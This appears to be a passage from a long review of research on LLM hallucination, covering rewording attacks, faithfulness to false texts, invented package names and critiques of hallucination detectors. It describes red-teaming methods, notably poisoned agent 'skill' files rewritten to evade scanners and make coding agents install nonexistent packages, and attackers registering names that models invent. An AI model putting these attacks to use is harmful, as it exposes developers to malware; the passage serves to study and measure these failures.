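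Human experts found a smaller effect than GPT-4o did. On a sample of replies, the experts' scores rose by 2.10 for LLaMA-2 and 2.00 for GPT-4o mini, while GPT-4o's scores rose by 3.25 and 3.15. In an earlier test scored by humans, accuracy fell from 91.67% to 66.67% on less concrete questions. That test may have had as few as 12 questions, because all its accuracy rates are multiples of 1/12.

Giving GPT-4o mini Google search results barely changed its scores. With search, it scored 2.92 on the original questions and 4.80 on the rewritten ones. Prompting the model to analyse the confusing parts of a question before answering worked better, lowering the scores to 1.84 and 3.36. This fits the suspicion that unclear questions cause much of the hallucination, since looking up facts doesn't help a model that has misunderstood what the user wants.

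### Questions about a supplied text

Many commercial systems retrieve documents and have a model answer from them. A reworded question could cause such a system to retrieve worse documents, so Sharma and colleagues gave the models the same text each time and changed only the question. The models also always output the most probable next token, which rules out random sampling as a cause of hallucinations, a possibility that complicates SECA's results.

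An adapted version of SECA works without probabilities, so it can be used on models behind a commercial interface. A judge model rates how faithful each reply is to the text, and the search keeps the rewordings that lead to the least faithful replies. The final check for mutual entailment still applies. The table gives the percentage of faithful answers before and after this attack on three datasets. ANAH-v2 has short texts on a broad range of topics, FailSafeQA has long company filings, and FaithEval has texts that contradict common knowledge.

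| Model | ANAH-v2 | FailSafeQA | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 100 → 86 | 100 → 84 | 86 → 48 |
| GPT-5-nano | 100 → 78 | 98 → 72 | 84 → 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 → 76 | 94 → 72 | 72 → 22 |
| GPT-5-chat | 100 → 90 | 96 → 82 | 92 → 38 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 100 → 60 | 98 → 46 | 82 → 36 |

Sharma and colleagues say they used 100 examples per dataset, but every percentage in the table is even, which suggests they used 50. GPT-5-mini would then have dropped from 36 faithful answers on FaithEval to 11. With so few examples, a 95% confidence interval for the 22% score runs from about 13% to 35%, but the drop is large even at the top of that range.

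The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, both guides the search and produces the final score, so the search will find the judge's mistakes as well as the target's. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 75% and 87% of the judge's hallucination verdicts, and with 82% and 89% of its equivalence verdicts.

Some of the printed rewordings would fail a stricter test. One original question asks what people initially suspected had caused an earthquake in South Korea, and the text names a fault. The rewording asks for the leading theory, but the text reports that experts later disagreed. MiniMax-M2.1 declined to answer, which is at least defensible. Another rewording asks which companies compete with an investment firm, but the quoted part of the text lists only types of company.

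Other examples are clearer errors. Gemma-3-1B correctly called a German warehouse a granary when asked about its original purpose, but when asked about the "initial intent" behind it, the model claimed that the aim was to transform concrete silo technology. According to the text, the building did change that technology, but this was not the reason for building it.

Most of the failures did not involve made-up content. Another model labelled each failure on five aspects, with more than one label allowed:

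- Abstentions, in which the model refused, hedged or claimed to lack information, made up 22.7% to 56.4% of failures, depending on the attack.
- Reasoning errors made up 17.6% to 35.5%.
- Misreadings of the text made up 10.7% to 21.9%.
- Failures to follow the task made up 8.0% to 27.1%.
- Unsupported or fabricated content made up only 5.9% to 19.6%.

The five rates for the attack in the table above add up to 81%, so at least 19% of its failures received none of the labels.

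Counting abstentions as hallucinations makes some sense, because "unable to answer" is a false statement about a text that contains the answer. But an abstention doesn't mislead the user about the world as an invented fact does, and the judge's instructions allow a model to admit that a text is insufficient. Many of the open models' abstentions occurred because the attacks were designed to produce "Unable to answer". The attacks on the commercial models had no such target, yet about 23% of those models' failures were still abstentions. Rewording therefore seems to make models less reliable in several ways, including fabrication.

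Another attack keeps the question word for word and adds up to three tokens at the end. In one example, adding a single "A" led Llama-3.2-1B to write out a list of options from A to D and choose a wrong one. A user could easily leave a stray character like this by accident. On FaithEval, the attack succeeded on 41% to 82% of the questions that the five open models had originally answered faithfully.

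### When the supplied text is deliberately false

The share of faithful answers fell by an average of 46 percentage points on FaithEval, 26 on FailSafeQA and 22 on ANAH-v2. FaithEval's texts are deliberately false, so a model that gives a true answer can be unfaithful to the text.

One text is about devil facial tumour disease, a cancer that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting each other. The text concludes that this is a non-infectious disease of the cell cycle. MiniMax-M2.1 repeated that in reply to the original question. After the question changed, it called the disease a transmissible cancer, which is true. Sharma and colleagues present this as a successful attack. (The reworded question asks for a "modern biological classification", which invites outside knowledge, and the text itself describes living cancer cells moving between animals. So even the verdict that the answer is unfaithful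 is debatable.)

In the H-Neurons study, by contrast, Gao and colleagues counted it as over-compliance when a model followed FaithEval's made-up facts. The two studies would therefore score the same replies as follows.

| Reply about the disease | True? | Faithful to the text? | Sharma and colleagues | H-Neurons study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a non-infectious disease of the cell cycle | No | Yes | Correct | Over-compliance |
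| It is a transmissible cancer | Yes | No | Hallucination | No over-compliance |

Both rules make sense separately. A company that wants answers from its own documents needs a model that sticks to them, while a patient who pastes in a false article needs a model that objects. But the rules can't both measure the same behaviour. If hallucination is a form of over-compliance, they should rise and fall together. On FaithEval, a model that switches from the text's false answer to the true one counts as less compliant but as hallucinating more, only because of how the researchers define the terms.

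This conflict affects how to interpret other results. In Nguyen's replication, the model followed the made-up passages about six percentage points more often when the H-Neurons were amplified, which supports the link with over-compliance. Under Sharma and colleagues' rule, however, the same result would mean that amplifying "hallucination neurons" reduced hallucination. GPT-5-mini's drop from 72% to 22% could likewise be read as a reduction in over-compliance, although refusals and reasoning errors probably account for part of it.

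A defender of the over-compliance view could limit it to factuality hallucinations. This would remove the contradiction, but then Sharma and colleagues' results, like any other test of faithfulness to a false text, would no longer count as evidence about the same behaviour. Researchers could instead make the request explicit by pairing each false text with two questions, one about what the text claims and one about what is true. A model that follows the text on the first question and rejects it on the second has done what the user wanted both times. Scaling the H-Neurons or rewording the questions in both conditions would show whether the model becomes more likely to follow the text, less accurate or just more erratic.

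### Models that reason before answering

SECA only targets models that answer immediately. Liang and colleagues explain that the length of a model's reasoning is unpredictable, which makes it hard to locate the token whose probability the search should raise. Reasoning first might have prevented the error in the algebra example, where the model chose its answer before calculating anything.

*REALISTA* (2026), a later method, searches beyond a limited set of rewordings. For each question, it collects rewordings that keep the meaning and represents each one as a direction in a model's internal space. It then looks for the most damaging combination of these directions and turns the result back into text. For example, if one rewording moves the representation by (1, 0) and another by (0, 2), combining half of each moves it by (0.5, 1), which neither does alone. Restricting the search to these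 directions should preserve the meaning, whereas earlier searches in the internal space often produced text that was no longer a valid rewording.

The method succeeded against large reasoning models that wrote free-form answers, where earlier realistic attacks fail, so reasoning is not a complete defence. But the failure of the earlier attacks is reassuring for ordinary users, who are less likely to hit on a harmful wording by chance if a dedicated search has trouble finding one.

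It is unclear how far these results apply to the best current models. Sharma and colleagues found no general trend with model size, but they say their tests focused on smaller models without reasoning and leave larger reasoning models to future work.

### What rewording shows about ordinary hallucination

The best-supported finding is that a model can have the information it needs to answer correctly and still fail to use it. The models normally answer SECA's questions correctly, and in most of Sharma and colleagues' tests the answer is in the prompt. This is evidence against missing information as the cause. It is also evidence against a failed check on familiar names, because a careful rewording keeps the names.

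The results don't establish that rewording makes models less accurate on average. SECA starts from questions that the models get right, so it can't detect rewordings that turn wrong answers into right ones, and some must do so. Rewording may have improved Llama-3.2-1B's answers even under attack. The model gave faithful answers to 88% of the original ANAH-v2 questions and 92% of those that PAIR had reworded, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

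To estimate how often rewording triggers hallucinations in ordinary use, researchers would need questions that the model gets wrong as well as right, and rewordings by real users who aren't trying to cause errors. They could ask each version once and count changes in both directions. If answers changed from correct to false about as often as the reverse, rewording would make the model inconsistent without raising its overall error rate. Users could then ask the same question in two ways and distrust answers that disagree.

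The effect of rewording is also not specific to hallucination, since the same searches produced refusals, reasoning errors and misreadings. As with the gradient attack, no one has run the control, which is to search for wordings that make a model's answers correct. Until someone does, the evidence suggests that wording affects a model's answers in general, and that hallucinations are just the changes these researchers were looking for.

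## What models do with made-up names, altered evidence and innocuous instructions

Asking for a software package that doesn't exist often triggers a hallucination, and so does a form with a field that the model can't honestly fill in. Both are much simpler than searching through hundreds of rewordings. These cases help decide between two of the accounts. If a check on familiar names governs hallucination, a made-up name should trigger the check and the model should decline, however the user words the request, unless the name resembles a real one. If over-compliance governs hallucination, the wording should matter more than the name, and a model should invent more when a request leaves less room for "I don't know".

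Both the name and the wording seem to matter, but few studies have varied them separately.

### Requests for software that does not exist

Developers install packages, reusable pieces of code, by name from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests to trick models. Many name a package or feature that doesn't exist. Others ask for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. A smaller group includes misspelled package names and altered textbook problems. The researchers tested 17 open models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, on these requests and 91 similar ones that have a proper solution.

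A response counted as a hallucination if its code relied on something nonexistent or claimed to do the impossible, even if the model warned the user first. By this rule, the models hallucinated on 54% of the 270 requests and refused 31%. They wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 solvable requests, so general caution doesn't explain the 31% refusal rate.

| What the request named | Hallucination rate |
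|---|---|
| Nonexistent npm package (JavaScript) | 94% |
| Nonexistent crate (Rust) | 87% |
| Nonexistent C header | 76% |
| Nonexistent Go module | 63% |
| Nonexistent PyPI module (Python) | 63% |
| Nonexistent Java API | 33% |
| Misspelled real package | 14% |

Each category contains only 6 to 20 requests, so the differences between languages may partly reflect the particular names the researchers chose.

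Differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%. Eleven requests drew hallucinations from all 17 models, and ten drew none from any model. Each request appeared in only one of ten phrasings, so the 34% combines the effects of the name, the task and the phrasing. It supports the check only to the extent that the name contributed.

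Phrasing affected the hallucination rate, which was 64% when the request was for internal documentation and 63% when it was part of modernising a service, but 44% for a casual question and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Dasu and colleagues put the gap between the documentation phrasing and the two kinds of question at 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 34. This comparison exaggerates the effect because it sets the highest of ten rates against the two lowest. Judging by the width of the reported intervals, the highest and lowest of ten rates would typically be about 17 points apart even if phrasing made no real difference. Explicit pressure had little effect. The rate was 52% when the user mentioned a deadline and 56% when the request came from a manager, both close to the average.

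On impossible tasks, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those of 80 billion or more. For nonexistent packages and features it fell only from 88% to 61%, and for npm packages and Rust crates from 100% to 85%. The smaller models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which may account for some of the improvement. A model can learn a general reason why an exact count needs more memory, but no general rule reveals that nobody has published a package under a plausible name, just as none reveals a person's birthday.

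In about 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, so it had apparently detected the problem but wrote the code anyway. The share was 4% for the two oldest models and 29% for the three that hallucinated least. These figures are rough, because the judge model and a human agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of a sample. Many of the warnings probably concerned impossible tasks rather than unknown names, since most of the code that followed them was wrong only in what it claimed to do.

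### Names that models supply themselves

In those tests the user supplied the false name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent one on their own. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 each answered about 40,000 ordinary programming requests, and 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the opposite of the result for planted names.

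Both studies tested DeepSeek V3.2, although its developer may have changed the model behind the interface around the time of the second. It hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates. When it chose JavaScript packages itself, only 2.9% of its mentions were false. Over-compliance would explain this gap, but so would the simpler fact that a model choosing freely can pick a package it knows.

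Even the low rate is a security problem, because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and wait for developers to install it. Churilov found 104 names that all five models made up. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had hosted malware, which the registries removed. However, only about 1% of the hallucinated names had been registered within six months.

### Asking whether something exists

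In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) kept the invented name fixed and changed the question. They built more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a large collection of text. They counted every reply as a hallucination unless the model abstained. Six open models hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether the thing exists and 33.4% of questions about what it means. The table shows rates for invented terms in four models, including two outside those six.

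| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% |

GPT-OSS nearly always recognizes an invented term when asked whether it is real, yet it defines the term more than half the time when asked for a definition. Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when a question presupposes that the thing exists. But the question about origins presupposes this too, and Llama and Gemini almost never invented a date. These two models may fabricate more when an answer is easier to improvise. A reader could guess a meaning for "entermolecule chemistry" from its parts, but not a date.

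The same study also provides evidence that abstention depends on how familiar a concept is to the model. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, abstention on invented concepts correlated more strongly with abstention on rare real concepts (0.755) than with abstention on common ones (0.322). A model that responded only to the wording of the question should treat rare and common concepts alike.

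### Evidence that contradicts memory or buries the answer

AutoDebug, an early black-box method, changes the evidence instead of the question. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *ReEval*, the method's later name, started with questions that ChatGPT answered correctly when it had a supporting passage. They then had ChatGPT alter the passage in one of two ways:

- In answer swapping, ChatGPT makes up a wrong answer and rewrites the passage to support it. A passage that dated the rise of Athens as the wealthiest Greek city state to the late 6th century BCE now gives the early 4th century. A model passes if it gives the new date.
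- In context enriching, the supporting sentence stays but ChatGPT merges it into a summary of related Wikipedia passages. The researchers made two versions for each question, and a model had to answer correctly with both. They used only questions that ChatGPT could not answer from memory.

On a set of search-engine questions that ChatGPT had originally answered correctly, its accuracy fell to 77% with swapped answers and 62% with enriched passages. Of the questions GPT-4 had originally answered correctly, it still got 85% right with swapped answers and 74% with enriched passages. A prompt meant to keep models faithful to the passage did not help consistently, and it lowered GPT-4's overall accuracy on enriched passages from 68% to 58%.

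Flawed passages may have caused some of these failures. Human judges found that 91% of the swapped passages supported the intended answer, as did 92% of the passages in one enriched version and 89% in the other. If faults in the two enriched versions are independent, about 18% of questions have at least one faulty enriched passage, which could account for much of GPT-4's 26% loss.

The altered passages also transferred between models. On a sample of 500 questions, GPT-4 answered 74% correctly with passages that ChatGPT had enriched, but only 38% with passages that GPT-4 had enriched. Yu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's skill at combining information into denser text. The way they selected questions may also explain the gap. If they chose new questions for each generator, only GPT-4's set excluded the questions GPT-4 could answer from memory.

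Neither view explains the enriched passages well. They contain the answer and the question is unchanged, so the model has no missing fact to detect and no extra pressure to invent one. Answer swapping, like FaithEval, creates a conflict between truth and faithfulness. *MemoReason* (2026), a later benchmark, avoids this conflict by replacing the real names in a document with fictional ones. A useful knowledge check would have to let the model answer in that case, because the document still contains the information even though the names are unfamiliar.

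### Instructions that look harmless

Coding agents can load "skills", files of standing instructions that users often download from strangers. Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmless Yet Harmful*, altered such files to make agents suggest more nonexistent packages, without naming a package or asking for anything openly malicious. An automated search produces one version by repeatedly rewriting a skill and keeping the variants that produce the most false names. For a stealthier version, a language model rewrites the skill so that the changes read naturally.

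In one test, a Qwen coding model given an ordinary skill included a nonexistent package in 3.5% of its responses. This rose to 57.8% with the searched version and 8.3% with the stealthier one. The searched version also raised GPT-5's rate from 1.3% to 29.3%. But ten computer science students found it fairly suspicious, rating it 5.0 out of 7 on average, and only half would have enabled it. They rated the stealthier version almost the same as an ordinary skill. In tests with three complete agent systems, that version led the agents to run installation commands for nonexistent packages in 28% to 43% of cases, compared with 1% to 3% for the ordinary skill.

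A response counts toward the rate if even one package in it is false, so a skill that makes the model list more packages can raise the rate without making any single name more likely to be false. If 1% of names are false, a response with three names has a 3% chance of including a false one, and a response with 20 has an 18% chance. Longer lists probably don't explain the whole increase, because encouraging the model to be inventive raised the rate to 45% by itself, while demanding completeness left it at 3.6%.

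This is weaker support for over-compliance than it first appears. A model that proposes speculative packages when invited to be inventive is partly following instructions. Liang and colleagues raised the same objection to prompts that order a false answer. Demanding completeness is closer to simply pressuring the model to answer, and it had almost no effect.

Most of the scanners Hsu and colleagues tried did not flag the altered skills, because the text contains no malicious command. Restricting the agent to a list of approved packages removed the problem but also prevented developers from trying new libraries. Checking whether a package exists reportedly made no difference, which is puzzling because the study defines a hallucinated package as one that PyPI doesn't list. In practice, such a check would stop working once an attacker had registered the name.

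### Forms with no room for "I don't know"

The clearest evidence for pressure to answer comes from a test without invented names. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it made up a reaction in one of 40 trials. It never did so when it filled in a form that offered "insufficient evidence" as an option. When the form required a choice of sentiment and didn't offer that option, it made up a reaction in all 40 trials.

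With the last form, a model can only enter something false or break the format, so a rate of 100% is less surprising. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials, although it had often made up a reaction in prose. The nine open models could not get much worse, because they already fabricated in 65% to 100% of trials when writing prose.

In a similar but more informative test with customer support calls, GPT-5.5 had no transcript and still chose a mood for the customer in all 20 trials. But in the free-text field for a representative quote, it never made one up and wrote that none was available.

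### Which view the results favour

GPT-5.5's behaviour fits over-compliance best, because the available information stayed the same and only the opportunity to answer honestly changed. A check for whether a name is familiar can't explain the behaviour, because there were no unfamiliar names. A broader check for whether the evidence is available could explain it only if the check worked when the model answered in prose but stopped affecting the answer when the model filled in the form.

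The link between rare and invented concepts fits the knowledge check better than over-compliance. The range from 94% for npm packages to 33% for Java APIs may also fit it better, if invented npm names look more like real ones. Over-compliance also predicts the low rate for misspelled packages, because the model can correct the spelling and give the user what they want. This makes the low rate weaker evidence for Dasu and colleagues' interpretation that models notice suspicious names.

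Both views allow for a model that warns the user and then writes the code, or that denies a term exists in one reply and defines it in another. On the recognition account, the warning is correct but too weak to stop the model from writing the code, and over-compliance would explain why. But the results for deadlines and managers suggest that over-compliance doesn't simply grow with social pressure.

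Results from inside one small model, Qwen3-4B, also hint at a connection. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared questions that differed only in whether a name was real or fictional, and requests that differed only in whether they were harmful. Subtracting the direction for refusing harmful requests made the model invent an actress for a nonexistent film character. But the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.19, compared with the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues found in other models with different prompts.

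A better test would vary familiarity and pressure independently. Researchers could invent package names, some resembling real ones and some not, and use each name in both an open question and an instruction to return only code. The table uses made-up hallucination rates to show what each view might predict.

| Invented name | Request | If the check governs | If compliance governs |
|---|---|---|---|
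| Looks unfamiliar | Open question | 10% | 10% |
| Looks unfamiliar | Order for code only | 15% | 70% |
| Looks familiar | Open question | 70% | 15% |
| Looks familiar | Order for code only | 75% | 75% |

The two middle rows distinguish the two views. Adding real but obscure packages would show whether a model that declines more often is selective or just cautious. With an open model, the researchers could also record the recognition signal for each name. If the model invented a package when ordered to write code, while the signal still indicated an unfamiliar name, the pressure to comply would be acting after the recognition check. If the order changed the signal itself, that pressure would be causing the check to fail, and the two views would describe parts of the same process.

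## Whether internal detectors measure hallucination or something that accompanies it

A detector can reach a high AUROC just by recognising hard questions or certain topics. Answer length and the model's low confidence in its answer can also help. Internal detectors usually score much lower in experiments that remove these clues, though some signal remains.

### Moving a detector to another dataset

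A detector that measures hallucination itself should also work on datasets it was not trained on. HalluShift, which measures changes between a model's layers, seems to do so. Dasgupta and colleagues trained it on LLaMA-2-7B's answers to TruthfulQA and got an AUROC of 0.884 on TyDiQA-GP, slightly above the 0.876 they got by training on TyDiQA-GP. They describe the drops in performance for other pairs of datasets as minimal.

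The result is encouraging because TyDiQA-GP, unlike TruthfulQA, supplies a passage. But the same model answered both sets of questions under the same length limit, and BLEURT, an automatic score, labelled both sets of answers. If BLEURT penalizes something other than falsehood, such as wordiness, a detector that learned to spot wordy answers would transfer just as well.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test, with four open models and ten datasets that ranged from trivia to arithmetic and the sentiment of film reviews. Their detector was a probe, a simple classifier that reads one hidden state, here the one at the answer token. They trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others.

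Most of the scores were above 0.5, but that alone doesn't show transfer. Orgad and colleagues counted any score below 0.5 as its mirror image, so 0.35 became 0.65. They did this because a reversed signal is still a signal, but it means that even a useless probe will usually score a little above 0.5. The transferred probes rarely did better than a much simpler detector, the lowest score that the model gave to any token in its answer. The main exceptions were pairs of datasets that needed similar skills, such as trivia and film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth and no universal one.

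Clues from the dataset can also inflate a detector's score when it isn't moved to a new dataset. RAGTruth, a set of responses based on supplied documents, covers three tasks. LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into text, 52% when answering questions and 46% when writing summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. The rule's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses attention and feed-forward layers.

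Suppose a model hallucinates in 80% of responses on one task and 20% on another, with equally many responses to each. A rule that scores each response only by its task's hallucination rate ranks the hallucination above the correct answer in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and ties in 32%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.80, even though the rule can't separate hallucinations from correct answers within either task. ReDeEP's scores within the three tasks were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.64, all well below its overall score.

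Detectors that use hidden states can easily take this shortcut. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a structured data format, and a linear classifier on the hidden states recognised it perfectly. When Dubanowska and colleagues moved five detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about passages, the overall AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. Linear probes reached 0.64 to 0.69 within single RAGTruth tasks, so some signal remains once the task is fixed, but it did not transfer to SQuAD.

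*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports better transfer. Its probes, also trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.837 to 0.943 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, and lower on dialogue and summaries. HaluEval may be an easy test, though, because it supplies ready-made false answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got an AUROC of 0.98 there with a score that only compares the wording of the false and reference answers. When they had a model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, the AUROC of their detector DRIFT fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Probes trained on RAGTruth can't have learned HaluEval's quirks directly, but the false answers in both sets may share some surface features.

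### Question difficulty

A probe can respond to a question's difficulty before the model has written anything. Orgad and colleagues compared probes at the last token of the question with probes at the answer. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for the chat versions of two models. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to.

| Model | Dataset | Lowest token score in the answer | Probe at the end of the question | Probe at the answer |
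|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | Winobias | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | Winobias | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The model has not yet given an answer at the end of the question, so a score of 0.76 there must come from the question itself, such as its topic or how likely the model is to know the answer. On TriviaQA, reading the answer raises the score by only 0.09 for Mistral and 0.06 for Llama. Detectors that seem to find hallucinations on trivia could therefore be mostly estimating how difficult the question is. In mathematics, reading the answer adds at least 0.20, perhaps because a model can make mistakes on problems it is able to solve.

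To hold question difficulty constant, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to the same question and used the probe to pick the one most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy on all three datasets they tried. For some groups of questions, including those the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right, the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points. Difficulty can't explain this, because all 30 answers were to the same question. This is the best evidence here that hidden states carry information about the answer itself. However, each probe was trained on the dataset it was tested on, so the experiment doesn't show that this information has the same form in other datasets.

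### Labels and answer length

Training or scoring a detector requires labels for which answers are false. Researchers often assign these labels using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order. The ROUGE-L score is the harmonic mean (F1) of the fraction of the answer's words that match and the fraction of the reference's words that match. A common rule counts any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination.

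Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". One of the answer's six words matches, and that word is the whole reference, so the score is 2 × (1/6 × 1)/(1/6 + 1) = 0.29. The rule labels this true sentence as a hallucination, although the single word "Paris" would get a perfect score. A detector that only measures length would appear very accurate under such labels.

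*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) rescored several detectors using GPT-4o mini to judge correctness. On 200 answers that people also rated, agreement with the human ratings was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for ROUGE. Many of these answers were chosen because the two methods disagreed on them, so the sample exaggerates how often ROUGE is wrong. The table gives average AUROCs over three sets of questions. Semantic entropy measures how much several answers to one question differ in meaning, and Eigenscore measures how much the model's hidden states differ across those answers.

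| Detector | Mistral-7B, ROUGE labels | Mistral-7B, judge's labels | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE labels | Llama-3.1-8B, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |

The new labels lowered every detector's score on Mistral but slightly raised two of the three on Llama. The largest drop was in perplexity's score on Mistral's answers to web questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that percentage is relative to the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

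Length remained a good predictor even with the judge's labels. When the prompt included five example answers, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.693 for Mistral, compared with 0.694 for Eigenscore. For Llama, length had an AUROC of 0.671, compared with 0.747 for Eigenscore and 0.784 for perplexity. Eigenscore correlated with length at more than 0.8 in both models, so it may largely be a compute-intensive measure of length.

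Janiak and colleagues suggest that false answers may be longer because a model elaborates on its mistakes. But they also counted refusals as hallucinations, which they are not in the ordinary sense. An apology for not knowing is much longer than a name or a date, so length could predict their hallucination labels partly because refusals are long.

This criticism applies only partly to HalluShift's labels, because they come from BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity that doesn't simply count shared words. Janiak and colleagues didn't test BLEURT or any detector that learns from labels. They did test BERTScore, which also compares texts using a neural network, and it matched the judge's verdicts less well than ROUGE did, so a learned score isn't automatically a better label.

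HalluShift's results on HaluEval's summaries suggest a problem with the labels. The detector had an accuracy of 99% but an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. Both can be true only if nearly all the summaries have the same label and the detector gives almost all of them that label. BLEURT may have marked almost every summary as false because few summaries closely match a reference. Dasgupta and colleagues present the accuracy as a success beside ChatGPT's 58.53%, even though the detector ranked the summaries barely better than chance.

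HalluShift could also indirectly detect answer length, because it uses the lowest token probability and a count of improbable tokens. If each token had a 5% chance of falling below some level of confidence, 23% of five-token answers and 87% of 40-token answers would contain at least one such token. Researchers could measure how much of HalluShift's 0.899 depends on wording and length by having people relabel the TruthfulQA answers and comparing HalluShift with answer length.

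### Confident hallucinations

Many detectors, including HalluShift in part, rely on low confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for hallucinations that such detectors would miss. They chose questions that a model answered correctly both in its default reply and in five random samples. They then added text before each question, in which either a child asks for help with a school project or a student called Bob is taking a test, and kept the cases in which the model now gave a false answer.

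They measured confidence by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated false answers from correct ones, but between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations still counted as confident. With the child's introduction, about a fifth of the hallucinations from Mistral's chat version had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. For the base version, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.5, so chat training seems to have made confidence a worse guide to whether an answer is correct.

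Any imperfect measure leaves some errors on the wrong side of a threshold, so it is more telling that the same questions tended to produce confident errors under both introductions. For Mistral's chat version on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions that appeared in either set of confident hallucinations appeared in both, compared with 8% for random selections of hallucinations of the same size.

A weakness of the version with Bob is that the model may be portraying an average student when it answers wrongly. The text mentions that most students get at most three of the four questions right and that guessing is better than leaving a blank. The child's introduction doesn't encourage errors in this way, but it also produced confident mistakes.

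An average score can hide this problem. Suppose a detector uses only confidence, and 20 of every 100 hallucinations look exactly as confident as correct answers. If the detector separates the other 80 perfectly, its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, yet it does no better than chance on the 20 that are most likely to mislead a user. HalluShift's gain from adding token probabilities could have come entirely from the easier cases. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is, and reporting a detector's score for each combination would reveal such a gap.

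Hidden states contain information beyond the model's confidence. In Orgad and colleagues' table, the probe on hidden states at the answer outperforms the lowest token score in every row. But hidden states are less informative when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, where confidence is most misleading. When the researchers sorted questions by the model's behaviour over 30 samples, hidden states identified these questions with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many different answers.

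### Detectors that read another model's text

A second model that only reads an answer can often provide a signal almost as good as one from the model that wrote it, which suggests that an internal detector may not depend on something that happens while a model makes up an answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC on text that other models had written. *Grounding Probes* uses only the hidden states of a second model that reads the answer.

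*CHORD* (2026) offers only weak evidence against this. Three standard detectors fell to near chance when they were trained on one model's hidden states and tested on another's, across Llama, Qwen and Ministral models. The 500th entry of a Llama vector has no particular relation to the 500th entry of a Qwen vector, so the detectors were likely to fail even if both models had an equally good signal.

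If a probe works nearly as well on an observer model as on the model that wrote the text, it is probably detecting that a statement looks wrong or unsupported. This could still be a genuine and useful signal of hallucination, but it is weak evidence of a mechanism that produces hallucinations, because the observer didn't produce any.

### Natural and artificial hallucinations

Researchers often train and test detectors on errors they created themselves, which is quicker than waiting for a model to make enough mistakes. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) checked whether this works. Llama-2-13B summarised news articles, replied in conversations using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked every unsupported span, and these spans served as the natural hallucinations.

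For the synthetic ones, they used news summaries that people had edited to contain errors. In the other two tasks, they usually kept a correct reply and changed its source. For example, one reply calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century. It became unfaithful when they changed the source to describe him as one of the least well known.

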